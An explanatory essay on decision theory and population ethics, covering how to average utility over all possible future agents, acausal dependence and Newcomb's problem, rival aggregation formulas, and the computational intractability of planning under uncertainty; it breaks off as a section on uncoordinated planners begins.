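# Averaging over the agents of all possible futures: tractability, anticipation and acausal dependence

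## Future agents, probabilities and three kinds of dependence

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results are uncertain. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how well they will live. Both subjects bear on a simple-sounding procedure for being fair to the future, which is to list every agent who could come to exist, weight each one by the probability of the future that contains it, and choose the option that is best on average.

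Such a list is far too long for anyone to work through. A stranger worry is that a single average over everyone may link decisions that have no causal contact, even decisions in futures that exclude one another. Stating that worry properly requires some vocabulary.

### A tree of possible futures

A planner must decide whether to build a town on dry land or leave the land to a few farmers. If she builds, the wells may hold or fail. If she doesn't, the harvests may be good or poor. She considers the two outcomes of each choice equally likely, and estimates who would live in each of the four cases and how well their lives would go.

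```
Build the town
  |-- 1/2  wells hold:     Ada 6, Ben 6, Cleo 6
  |-- 1/2  wells fail:     Ada 2
Leave the land
  |-- 1/2  good harvests:  Dov 5, Eve 5
  |-- 1/2  poor harvests:  Dov 4, Eve 4
```

Each line with a probability is a possible future, meaning one complete way events could go after the present decision. The five people are possible agents because each exists in at least one possible future, whether or not it comes about, but at most three of them will ever live.

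Real trees have many more levels, because the people in them also make choices. Cleo, if she lives, may dig deeper wells or move away. The planner treats Cleo's choice as another uncertain event, so the probabilities on the tree already include the planner's beliefs about other agents' decisions. If the planner's own choice is evidence about those decisions, it may change the probabilities.

The number beside each name is a utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for that agent. One standard way to assign utilities uses lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility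 3/4.

An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For Ada, building the town has an expected utility of 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4. For Dov, leaving the land has an expected utility of 4.5. Ben's expected utility from building is harder to calculate because he doesn't exist in one of the two futures that follow, and it isn't obvious whether that future should count as a zero for him or not count at all. Even in this small tree, different kinds of averaging rank the options differently. The expected total is higher for building (10 against 9), but the average within each future, weighted by probability, is higher for leaving (4.5 against 4).

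### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

All those sums assume that Ada's 6 and Dov's 5 are on the same scale. The lottery method doesn't guarantee this, so comparing their utilities takes a further assumption. If we assign Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the numbers describe the same preferences as before. We could also double Dov's and Eve's utilities and still describe their preferences correctly, but then leaving the land would have the higher expected total, 18 to 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can agree on every ranking and every lottery even if one finds Cardiff wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad option.

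The economist John Harsanyi defended that assumption in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). Someone with a spare concert ticket, he writes, will ask which friend would enjoy the concert most, and in asking this already compares utilities. He models the comparison as a single function of two inputs, a person's circumstances and psychological characteristics. The function is the same for everybody because every difference between people goes into the second input. No one knows this function well. Harsanyi expects mistakes, above all about people whose cultural and social background is far from our own, but he denies that the risk of error makes the comparisons meaningless. That seems right for concert tickets, but agents living centuries from now are about as distant from us as they could be, so a planner should treat her utility estimates for them as tentative.

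Harsanyi also notes that adding up utilities requires a common unit but no common zero point, and that maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the mean. Both simplifications depend on a constant number of people, and he himself makes an exception for population policy. On the planner's tree, the number varies. Adding 10 to everyone's utility raises the total by 30 in the future where the wells hold, but by only 10 in the one where they fail. Averaging within each future removes that distortion but leaves a related one, because adding 10 to Ada's utility alone improves only the futures that contain her. The planner therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

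### Three ways in which decisions depend on each other

Even if utilities are comparable, the planner still has to work out how her decision bears on the decisions of later people, which it might do in three quite different ways.

The familiar kind of dependence is causal, and it runs forwards in time. For example, a father spends the family savings, and ten years later his daughter cannot afford to study abroad, so his decision has removed one of her options.

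An anticipatory effect is caused by a present forecast of a future decision, though it can look as if the future decision caused it. For example, a worker puts her savings into government bonds because she expects the government in thirty years to honour the debt. If that government is going to default and she fails to foresee it, she buys the bonds anyway. In the classic case, Ulysses predicts that he will stay on the sirens' island forever if he sails past unrestrained, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

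Threats work in the same way. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, Alice says she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat would leave her worse off. But Bob won't steal from her if he believes she is the sort of person who would carry it out anyway.

Two decisions depend on each other acausally when neither causes the other, but they vary together or an agent evaluates one by reference to the other. This kind of dependence does not require a forecast. Suppose two sisters in different cities are each deciding, on the same evening, whether to spend the holidays with their mother. They grew up together and weigh such things in much the same way. If one decides to go, she has good reason to think the other is deciding to go too, though neither has phoned and neither affects the other.

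Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a numerical example of this in *Functional Decision Theory*. Two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other person does. But because the two reason identically, they will almost certainly make the same choice and receive either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.

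Some theorists think it matters where such a correlation comes from. One source is a common cause. In a well-known imaginary case, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless, so deciding to smoke is merely evidence of cancer. Another source is a shared procedure. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, so anyone who sees one display can predict the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this second relation subjunctive dependence, and argue that it should guide choice, whereas the merely statistical correlation in the lesion case should not. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives a clearer example than any pair of humans could, in which several artificial agents run the same source code and their decisions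 are therefore logically connected.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case for acausal dependence, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with a good record has already studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. Nobody can now alter the contents.

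| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor filled the box based on its forecast of the agent's later choice, which is an ordinary anticipatory effect. The puzzle arises for the agent, because her choice is evidence about the box's contents but cannot influence them.

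Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice has no effect on what is in the box, so *p* is the same for both options:

- One box: *p* × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out ahead by $1,000 for every value of *p*. It makes no difference how accurate the predictor is.

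Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Now accuracy is everything. Write *R* for the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes:

- One box: *R* × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − *R*) × 1,001,000 + *R* × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000

Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that, with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy, *R*, exceeds 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the one in plain view.

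The evidential and causal rules both multiply the utility of each outcome by a probability and sum the results, and they differ only in which probability they use. For a state of the world that the act cannot affect, such as the contents of the box, the evidential rule uses the probability of that state given the act, while the causal rule uses its unconditional probability. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the contrast as one between an act's correlation with good outcomes and its causal effect on them.

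The evidential calculation works only if, given her choice, nothing else the agent knows changes how likely she thinks the forecast is to be right. People often leave this condition unstated. Neal illustrates it with a contestant who is a graduate student in philosophy. The predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Taking one box would tell her nothing new about it, and most evidential theorists would join the causal theorists in advising her to take both. Whether one decision is evidence about another depends on what the agent already knows, including what she knows about herself.

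Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Neal, a statistician, notes that fifty-seven years have passed without a consensus, and he favours taking both when predictions are good but well short of perfect. He also argues that someone with enough money could stage such a game today, using only statistical differences between groups of people. Everitt and colleagues give everyday examples of predictions that are rarely perfect but often much better than chance: spouses judging a partner's faithfulness, employers judging an employee's trustworthiness, and parents guessing what their children are doing.

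For a planner, the pattern of payoffs matters more than the boxes. If "the opaque box is full" is replaced with "the other person cooperates", Newcomb's table has the same payoffs as the table for the two people in separate rooms. The other person could also be a later planner who reasons as the present one does. Suppose each generation must decide whether to spare a forest for the next. A planner who finds herself inclined to fell it learns something about what planners like her tend to do, and so about what her successors will probably do to whatever she leaves them. Felling the forest also affects her successors causally, and it takes care to separate those effects from the evidence her inclination provides. The past can be relevant too. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which works out how to add up the preferences of all the agents in a world, treats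 Newcomb's problem as an illustration that the past can depend on a present action.

### Policies, plans and time consistency

Two newer theories redefine what an agent is choosing. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation.

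Wei Dai introduced UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent cares about a collection of worlds and does not set the probability of any of them to zero when it receives new information. It may ignore a world that its choice cannot affect, even logically, but that world stays in the collection. Someone who averages over all possible agents does something similar if she keeps counting Dov and Eve after the town is built.

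Whether she should go on counting them is partly a question of time consistency. A decision-maker is time-consistent if she still prefers the plan she chose when the time comes to carry it out. Ulysses is not time-consistent, because on shore he would most like to sail past the Sirens unrestrained and go home, but once he hears them sing he would rather stay. Knowing this, he treats his later choice as a fixed part of the decision tree and picks the best remaining option, which is to be tied to the mast.

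Everitt and colleagues note that an agent who always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is time-inconsistent, whereas one with a fixed end date is consistent. In 2030, a council that considers only the next thirty years gives no weight to a flood in 2061. In 2031 the flood falls within the thirty years it considers, and the council may regret its earlier plan even though it has learned nothing new.

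Outsiders may exploit such reversals. According to *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), if an agent's preferences change predictably, others can profit by trading with her before the change and reversing the trade afterwards. A well-understood way to avoid this is to start from fixed prior probabilities and update them on evidence in the standard Bayesian way, which makes a decision-maker consistent in any decision problem, according to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026). The paper contrasts her with someone who guards against the worst case, whose effective starting probabilities depend on the problem and on the decision rules available. A planner who averages over possible agents also has fixed probabilities, but she must choose whose utilities to average. If that choice changes as people are born and other futures are ruled out, her plans may change too, even though nobody's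 life has become better or worse than she expected.

### A longer sum, or a new connection?

One could argue that counting every possible agent only makes the planner's sum longer. Her decision would still affect later ones through causes and forecasts, and whether acausal dependence matters would depend on her decision theory, not on the length of the sum.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) gives an example that suggests otherwise. B wants the highest average welfare among everyone B could still affect, and must choose between creating three people with welfare 5 and creating one person with welfare 6. B has the same options whatever an earlier agent, A, decided, but which option is better depends on A's decision. After one of A's choices, B does best to create the single person, for an average of 6. After the other, the average also includes people added by A's choice, who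 lower it, and B does best to create the three, for an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. If B maximized total welfare instead, creating the three people would be better in both cases, because it would add 15 rather than 6.

In that case, A comes before B and can affect who is around when B chooses, so an ordinary causal path connects them. A pool of all possible agents doesn't require such a path. It would put Ada and Dov into one average even though no future contains them both, and a choice that affects only Ada might then be better or worse because of how Dov would have fared. Does averaging over all possible agents only make the sum longer, or does it also make otherwise unrelated decisions depend on each other?

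## Ways of averaging over possible agents

Which option is "best on average" depends on which average the planner takes. There are at least three, and they can favor different options even in a small choice. Suppose she can choose between Expand and Hold. Expand gives an even chance of 100 agents with utility 4 each or 10 agents with utility 10 each. Hold gives 30 agents with utility 6 each for certain.

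### Three formulas

Let *f* be a possible future, p(f) its probability if the planner takes the option in question, N(f) the number of agents in it, and U(f) the sum of their utilities. The sign Σ means the sum over all the futures that could follow from that option.

- Expected total = Σ p(f) × U(f)
- Expected average = Σ p(f) × U(f) / N(f)
- Pooled average = Σ p(f) × U(f), divided by Σ p(f) × N(f)

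| | Expand | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 1/2 × 400 + 1/2 × 100 = 250 | 180 |
| Expected average | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 10 = 7 | 6 |
| Expected number of agents | 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 10 = 55 | 30 |
| Pooled average | 250 / 55 ≈ 4.55 | 180 / 30 = 6 |

Expand has the higher expected total and the higher expected average, but Hold has the higher pooled average. The two averages part ways because they give equal weight to different things. In the expected average, the crowded future and the sparse one count equally, since they are equally likely. In the pooled average every possible agent counts equally, and ten elevenths of the pool live in the crowded future with utility 4. (The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions in anthropics differ in much the same way.)

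The pooled average sometimes ranks options in the same order as the total. For the town on dry land, the pooled average is 5 for building and 4.5 for leaving, while the expected totals are 10 and 9. The rankings must match here because each option has an expected population of two, so the planner divides both totals by the same number. The two rules can disagree only when the options have different expected populations.

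In that case the expected total also depends on where zero lies. Suppose each life adds its utility minus some critical level *c* to the total. Expand then scores 250 − 55*c* and Hold scores 180 − 30*c*, so Hold scores higher when *c* is above 2.8. The ranking under either average stays the same when everyone's zero moves by the same amount.

### People first or futures first

As written, all three formulas first combine the people within each future and then combine the futures. One could also work out how each person fares across all the futures and then combine the people.

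The expected total is the same in either order, just as a table of numbers has the same sum whether it is added by rows or by columns. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes two conditions for this: the same people exist whatever happens, and everyone's prospects use the same probabilities. If people disagree about how likely the futures are, and the planner uses each person's own estimate, the two orders can give different totals.

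They also differ if the planner gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a decision theory that permits this. The planner starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability rather than the probability itself. If the function squares the probability, a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's utility.

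Mogensen (2022), in the working-paper version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, applies that function to two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. They can have 5 each, or a coin toss can give one of them 11 and the other nothing. In the people-first order, the toss is better, because the total is 11 however the coin lands, compared with 10 without it. In the futures-first order, the toss is worth only 1/4 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, or 5.5 in all, so 5 each is better. With ordinary expectations, the toss would be worth 5.5 to each, or 11 in all, and the two orders would agree.

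Mogensen thinks that anyone who wants to respect other people's attitudes to risk should go futures-first, since Afryea and Beom-seok would both turn down the toss. But that order fails when different people exist in different futures. Ben, for example, exists only if the town's wells hold. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare at all in an outcome where she doesn't exist, so her expected welfare is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. The expected total is still defined because it requires only the total in each future, which is 18 if the wells hold and 2 if they fail.

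The planner could try to rescue the futures-first order by counting only people who are certain to exist. If she builds the town, that would be only Ada, and over a few centuries it would be almost nobody. She could instead set the utility of not existing at zero. Building is then worth 4 to Ada and 3 each to Ben and Cleo, which restores the expected total of 10. Some philosophers accept this, but Mogensen finds it incredible and borrows the philosopher John Broome's comparison that the non-existent no more have a level of welfare than logic has a temperature.

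She could also ask how each person fares given that they exist. A second example from the 2022 working paper shows that this goes badly wrong when combined with extra weight for bad outcomes. Three states are equally likely, and a dash marks someone who doesn't exist.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | – |

Now suppose Csaba also exists in state 3, with utility 1, a life worth living. Nobody else is affected, so it would be odd to think this made matters worse. But the planner's valuation falls if she works out each person's risk-weighted prospects given which population exists, adds them up, and then risk-weights the totals across populations. Before the change, the three states hold three different populations with totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the result is 4 + 4/9 × 6 ≈ 6.67. After it, states 2 and 3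 hold the same three people, so the rule treats each person as facing a gamble between those two states. Their prospects shrink to 2.5, 2.5 and 0.25, which total 5.25, and the result falls to 4 + 4/9 × 1.25 ≈ 4.56.

The risk weighting causes the fault, because its answer depends on how one groups the states. With ordinary expectations, the same steps give 8 before the change and about 8.33 after it, as they should.

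So a planner who sticks to ordinary expectations has a futures-first method that assigns no utility to non-existence. She takes each possible agent's expected utility given that the agent exists and weights it by the probability that the agent exists. For the town, this gives 4 × 1 for Ada and 6 × 1/2 each for Ben and Cleo. The sum is the expected total, 10, and dividing it by the sum of the weights, 2, gives the pooled average, 5. She cannot recover the expected average this way, because the weight it gives Ada's utility depends on how many others exist alongside her in each future.

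### What Harsanyi's theorem secures

None of this explains why a planner should add or average utilities at all, rather than, say, look only at the worst-off. The best-known answer is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, restates it in terms of what is better for people rather than what they prefer. It has three premises:

- What is good for each person, and what is good overall, both follow expected utility theory.
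- If one option is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.
- Swapping which person gets which life makes no difference to how good things are overall.

So one can measure overall goodness by the average of everyone's utility. Without the premise about swapping, Harsanyi could show only that overall goodness is some weighted average, which might count one person more than another. The theorem assumes that the same people exist in every outcome, so it doesn't show whether to use the average or the total.

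Thomas gives a second argument that is easier to follow and rests on weaker premises. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 9 and Bob has 1. It would be just as good to toss a coin for who gets the 9, since it doesn't matter which of them is better off. It would also be just as good if a single toss gave both of them 9 or both of them 1, because each would still face the same even chance. Ann and Bob are then in exactly the same position, so the only remaining question is how good an even chance of 9 or 1 is for one person. The result is a precise version of the "veil of ignorance", in which one ranks distributions of welfare as if one had an equal chance of being each person in them.

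Someone who cares about fairness may object that tossing a coin for the better life is better than giving it to Ann, and an egalitarian may object that the shared toss is better than separate fates because it guarantees equality. Thomas replies that anyone with such a view should be willing to accept a small loss for its sake. The egalitarian, for instance, would accept a slightly worse version of the shared toss, and so choose an option that gives Ann and Bob each a worse prospect. This reply seems strong if the only question is what is good for people, but it will not persuade an egalitarian who thinks equality matters in itself.

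When the population can vary, the lottery behind the veil includes a chance of not existing, and which outcome is better depends on how one values that chance. John Rawls took the person behind the veil to be certain of existing, which favors average utility, so that one person at 100 is better than a hundred people at 99. Gregory Kavka replied that this leaves out the interests of those who might not exist. If one has an equal chance of being anyone who exists in either of the outcomes compared, and not existing counts as zero, the veil supports total utility instead.

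Harsanyi's theorem extends in the same way if non-existence is given a utility. The premises then lead to the critical-level rule again, a total in which each life counts by how far its utility exceeds that of non-existence. Harsanyi wouldn't take this step and defended the average. A stricter view is that no prospect with a chance of non-existence is comparable with certain existence. Thomas points out that, behind the veil, options would then be comparable only if they had the same expected population. Expand and Hold, with expected populations of 55 and 30, would be incomparable, and a planner could hardly ever rank any options.

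Thomas finds it most intuitive that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as it is given that she exists. Suppose parents can either implant a frozen embryo or toss a coin to decide whether to implant it. If the child's life would have utility 10 under either plan, the two plans seem equally good for her, and the coin toss seems better for her than a certain life at 6. Applied behind the veil, this view gives the pooled average. Expand has 110 possible agents, each with an even chance of existing. The expected utility of a randomly drawn agent, given that she exists, is 100/110 × 4 + 10/110 × 10, or about 4.55.

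What seems right for one child is alarming for a whole population. An option with a 99 per cent chance that nobody ever lives, and a 1 per cent chance of ten agents with utility 10, has a pooled average of 10 and beats Hold easily. The empty futures simply drop out. (The expected average has trouble with them too, since it requires dividing by zero until someone stipulates a value for an empty world.)

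The pooled average can also rank an option higher even though its result, judged by the average within each future, is worse however things turn out. Suppose the coin that decides between Expand's two futures also decides the outcome of a third option. When Expand gives 100 agents at 4, the third option gives 10 at 3, and when Expand gives 10 at 10, it gives 100 at 9. Expand has the higher average whichever way the coin lands. Yet the third option's pooled average is 465/55, or about 8.45, against Expand's 4.55, because its larger population lives in its happier future. Thomas notes that an average rule of this kind does not always respect dominance, and I think this is the most serious objection to it.

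*Evaluating Intergenerational Risks* (Asheim and Zuber 2016) also pools all possible agents but doesn't weight them equally. It ranks them from worst off to best off, and each agent takes up space in the ranking equal to her probability of existing. The higher an agent ranks, the less her utility above a critical level counts. In Expand, the agents at 4 fill the first 50 places and those at 10 fill the last 5. If the weights fall steeply, little matters except the worst-off, and Hold wins because its worst-off are at 6 and Expand's are at 4. If the weights hardly fall, the rule approaches the expected total above the critical level, and Expand wins as long as that level is below 2.8. An agent's weight depends on who else is in the ranking, including people in futures that can't occur if hers does.

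### Selves, wills and power

Other writers have proposed explicit formulas for combining many agents, or many versions of one agent, across uncertain futures. The three below all aggregate over people first, for different reasons and with different side effects.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats one person's life as a group decision. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She doesn't value conformity all that highly now, but she would probably come to value it more in the police. So whose values should she use? Pettigrew's rule is to take, within each state of the world, a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to it, and then to weight the states by her present probabilities:

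V = Σ p(s) × (*a*₁*u*₁(s) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(s)), where the weights *a* sum to 1 in each state.

This is similar to the expected average, but weighted. In his view, only utilities need to be averaged. If someone decides for a group using the best probabilities she has, nobody can complain, because everyone wants the truth about the world, but they could complain if she used only her own values.

Pettigrew concedes that the result can depend on how finely one describes the states. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie. Every self he might become assigns a utility of 2 to being her parent and 1 to not being her parent, so he should adopt. But if he distinguishes the states in which Sophie is an introvert from those in which she is an extrovert, and tracks how his values would shift as he learned about her, he calculates a utility of 0 for adopting.

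The numbers in that example are questionable, because the probabilities he gives the detailed states make Sophie's temperament independent of what he learns about it. If they matched his own later beliefs, adopting would also come out at 2 under the detailed description. The general worry remains, though, because a later self's values may be correlated with facts that self never learns. His remedy is to describe states finely enough to include everything that any of one's selves will ever care about. That would be hard for someone choosing a career, and harder still for a planner considering whole populations.

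With many people and many generations, there is the further question of which people's values should apply to which future. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful institutions and AI systems to act on the "will of humanity", by which they mean everyone's considered preferences over all possible futures. They leave open how to combine different people's preferences, but in an appendix they suggest how to take the will of people not yet born into account. Without its dates and discount factors, the formula is:

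Σ p(i) × Σ p(j) × φ(i, W(j))

Here *i* is the future being judged, *j* is the future whose people judge it, W(j) is the will of those people, and φ measures how well *i* fits that will. The formula sums over *i* and *j* separately, so it multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. In the town example, the wells hold or fail with equal probability, so there are four pairs of *i* and *j*, each with a weight of 1/4. Half the weight therefore goes to people judging a future that cannot occur if theirs does. If the settlers in each future fully approved of their own (1) and rejected the other (0), the town would score 1/2. If the formula instead weighted each pair by the probability that *i* and *j* occur together, only the matching pairs would count and the town would score 1.

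The crossed sum is meaningful because a will, as Konya and colleagues define it, covers all possible futures, so Ben can have a view about the one in which the wells fail and he never lives. But letting his view count there is a substantial choice, and they give no argument for it. That choice also lets a change in what people want in one future alter the value of another, even though there is no causal path between the two.

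Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, discuss the order of aggregation explicitly. They design an AI system's goal around people's power rather than their welfare, where power means the ability to achieve whatever they might want. They measure an individual's power in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of four goals for certain has two bits, and less certain goals count for less.

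They combine people at each moment, then moments over time, then the different ways events could go. At a given moment, aggregate power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), summed over people,

where *I* is a person's power and the parameter ξ sets how strongly inequality counts against the result. With ξ = 1, two people with two bits each give P = 1, while one with three bits and one with one give only about 0.68. The steps over time and over uncertainty have a similar form, and penalise uneven and uncertain power in turn.

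Heitzig and Potham give four reasons for this order, which they call pragmatic. It produces a figure for humanity's current power, which helps in comparing generations or comparing people with AI systems. A transformed version of that figure can serve as a reward signal for training an AI system. The figure can also set a limit, so that the system helps its user only in ways that don't reduce human power in the long run. Finally, economists who study growth and climate policy usually aggregate over people before aggregating over time, although philosophers of welfare more often do the reverse.

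The alternative in their appendix first works out each person's lifetime power across time and uncertainty, and combines people last. Suppose Ada has three bits in odd years and one in even years, and Ben the opposite. Combining people at each moment counts every year as unequal, whereas starting from lifetimes counts the two lives as nearly equal and penalizes the unevenness within each life instead. The second description looks fairer. But because the alternative takes an expectation over futures for each person before combining people, it runs into Mogensen's problem as soon as some people exist in only some of the futures.

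The order Heitzig and Potham chose avoids that problem but, strangely, makes P fall with each additional person, who adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm. With ξ = 1, one person with one bit gives P = 1, two such people give 0, and three give about −0.58. Only someone with infinite power could join without lowering P, so the critical level is in effect infinite. This follows from their deliberate choice to make P measure how far people fall short of full power. It does no harm when the group is fixed, but a planner who used P to choose between populations would always have a reason to prefer fewer people. They expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings and don't try to solve them.

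They note that, for one setting of the parameter that governs uncertainty, a computer can do the calculation by working backwards from the final states, one step at a time. Even then, they expect many models of the world to be too large for an exact answer, and plan to develop approximations.

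## Why the exact average cannot be computed

The three averages for the town on dry land are easy to work out by hand, but nobody can compute them for a real decision. The usual word for this, "intractable", covers several different obstacles. The futures are too numerous to list. Planning with incomplete information can be hard even when there is little to keep track of. Trivial acts change who will be born. And some kinds of average may not exist at all.

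### The length of the list

If each of *T* steps can turn out in *b* ways, there are b^T futures. One event a day with two possible outcomes gives 2^365 futures in a year, or about 7.5 × 10^109, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

That looks hopeless, but a planner who wants the highest expected total can often do without the list. Suppose a town is either thriving or struggling in any given year. A thriving year adds 100 to the total and a struggling year adds 40. In a thriving year the council can spend 10 on upkeep, which gives the town a 90% chance of thriving the next year too. Without upkeep the chance is 50%. A struggling town has a 50% chance of recovering whatever the council does. The planner starts with the final year and works backwards:

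| Years left | Thriving, with upkeep | Thriving, no upkeep | Struggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 90 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 184 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 170 | 40 + 70 = 110 |
| 3 | 90 + 0.9 × 184 + 0.1 × 110 = 266.6 | 100 + 0.5 × 184 + 0.5 × 110 = 247 | 40 + 147 = 187 |

For each new row she needs only the better "thriving" figure and the "struggling" figure from the previous row. The council should pay for upkeep until the last year and then stop. With 365 steps she would do 1,095 short sums instead of listing 2^365 futures.

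Computer scientists call this dynamic programming, and the backwards calculation that Heitzig and Potham use for one setting of their power measure is an example. It works here because the total is additive. Whatever happened earlier adds the same amount to every continuation, so the planner can ignore it.

The pooled average takes a little more work because it is a ratio. The planner can guess a critical level *c*, use the recursion to find the highest expected total above that level, and adjust *c* until that total is zero. The resulting *c* is the best pooled average. For instance, Expand and Hold scored 250 − 55*c* and 180 − 30*c*. At *c* = 6, Hold scores 0 and Expand scores −80, so the best pooled average is 6. The expected average is harder to compute because she has to divide by the number of people in each complete future before adding across futures. Each state must therefore include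 a running count of people and utility, which makes the table larger.

The recursion's main weakness is that it needs an entry for every possible state of the world. If the state includes whether each of 300 inhabitants is ill or well, there are 2^300 states, again too many to list. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk et al., 2000) shows that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. When a very short description specifies a very large system, no method can always find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length.

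### What the planner cannot see

The council in that example always knows whether the town is thriving. Suppose instead that the town's prospects depend on the groundwater level, and the council learns only whether the wells ran dry each summer. It may learn little from one dry summer but a lot from three in a row, so the best decision can depend on the whole record. With two possible readings a year, there are over a billion possible records after thirty years, and a complete plan has to give an action for each. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, mention a more everyday example, in which parents must guess whether a baby is hungry from its fussing and the time since its last feed.

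Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for one over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Here the yes-or-no question is whether some plan reaches a given expected value. "Complete" means that the problem is in PSPACE and is as hard as any other problem there, so a fast method for planning would yield a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though the theorem doesn't rule it out. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even with unlimited preparation, the planner probably could not act optimally using modest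 time and memory at each step.

Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't help in general either. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) conclude that no method of designing a policy can both run efficiently and guarantee a result within a constant of the optimum, unless some classes of problem that seem different are the same.

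But these are worst-case results. They mean that every fast method fails on some problems, but the planner's problem may not be one of them. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) noticed that the planner never observes anything about the hidden state in the problems behind one of the older proofs. They showed that if observations are always at least somewhat informative, a planner can get as close as she likes to the optimum in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000 that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for 2^n.

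Dobson and colleagues have since weakened the condition. It now requires only that, whatever the true state, a guess based on the latest observation is right with at least some fixed probability ρ. If ρ is 1/2, the chance of seven wrong guesses in a row is below 1%. The planner doesn't know which guess was right, but she can assign probabilities to when the last right one occurred and use those probabilities to plan.

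This result helps with wells and babies but is less useful for whole societies. The definition of ρ implies that it cannot exceed the number of distinguishable observations divided by the number of possible states. If a planner can distinguish a million observations of a world with a trillion states, ρ is at most one in a million, and the time guarantee worsens exponentially as ρ shrinks.

### Planners who cannot confer

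So far we have considered a single planner who treats everyone else's choices as chance events. She might instead want the best plan for everyone to follow, with each later agent acting only on what that agent can see. Generations that share an aim are roughly in this position, since they cannot all consult one another.

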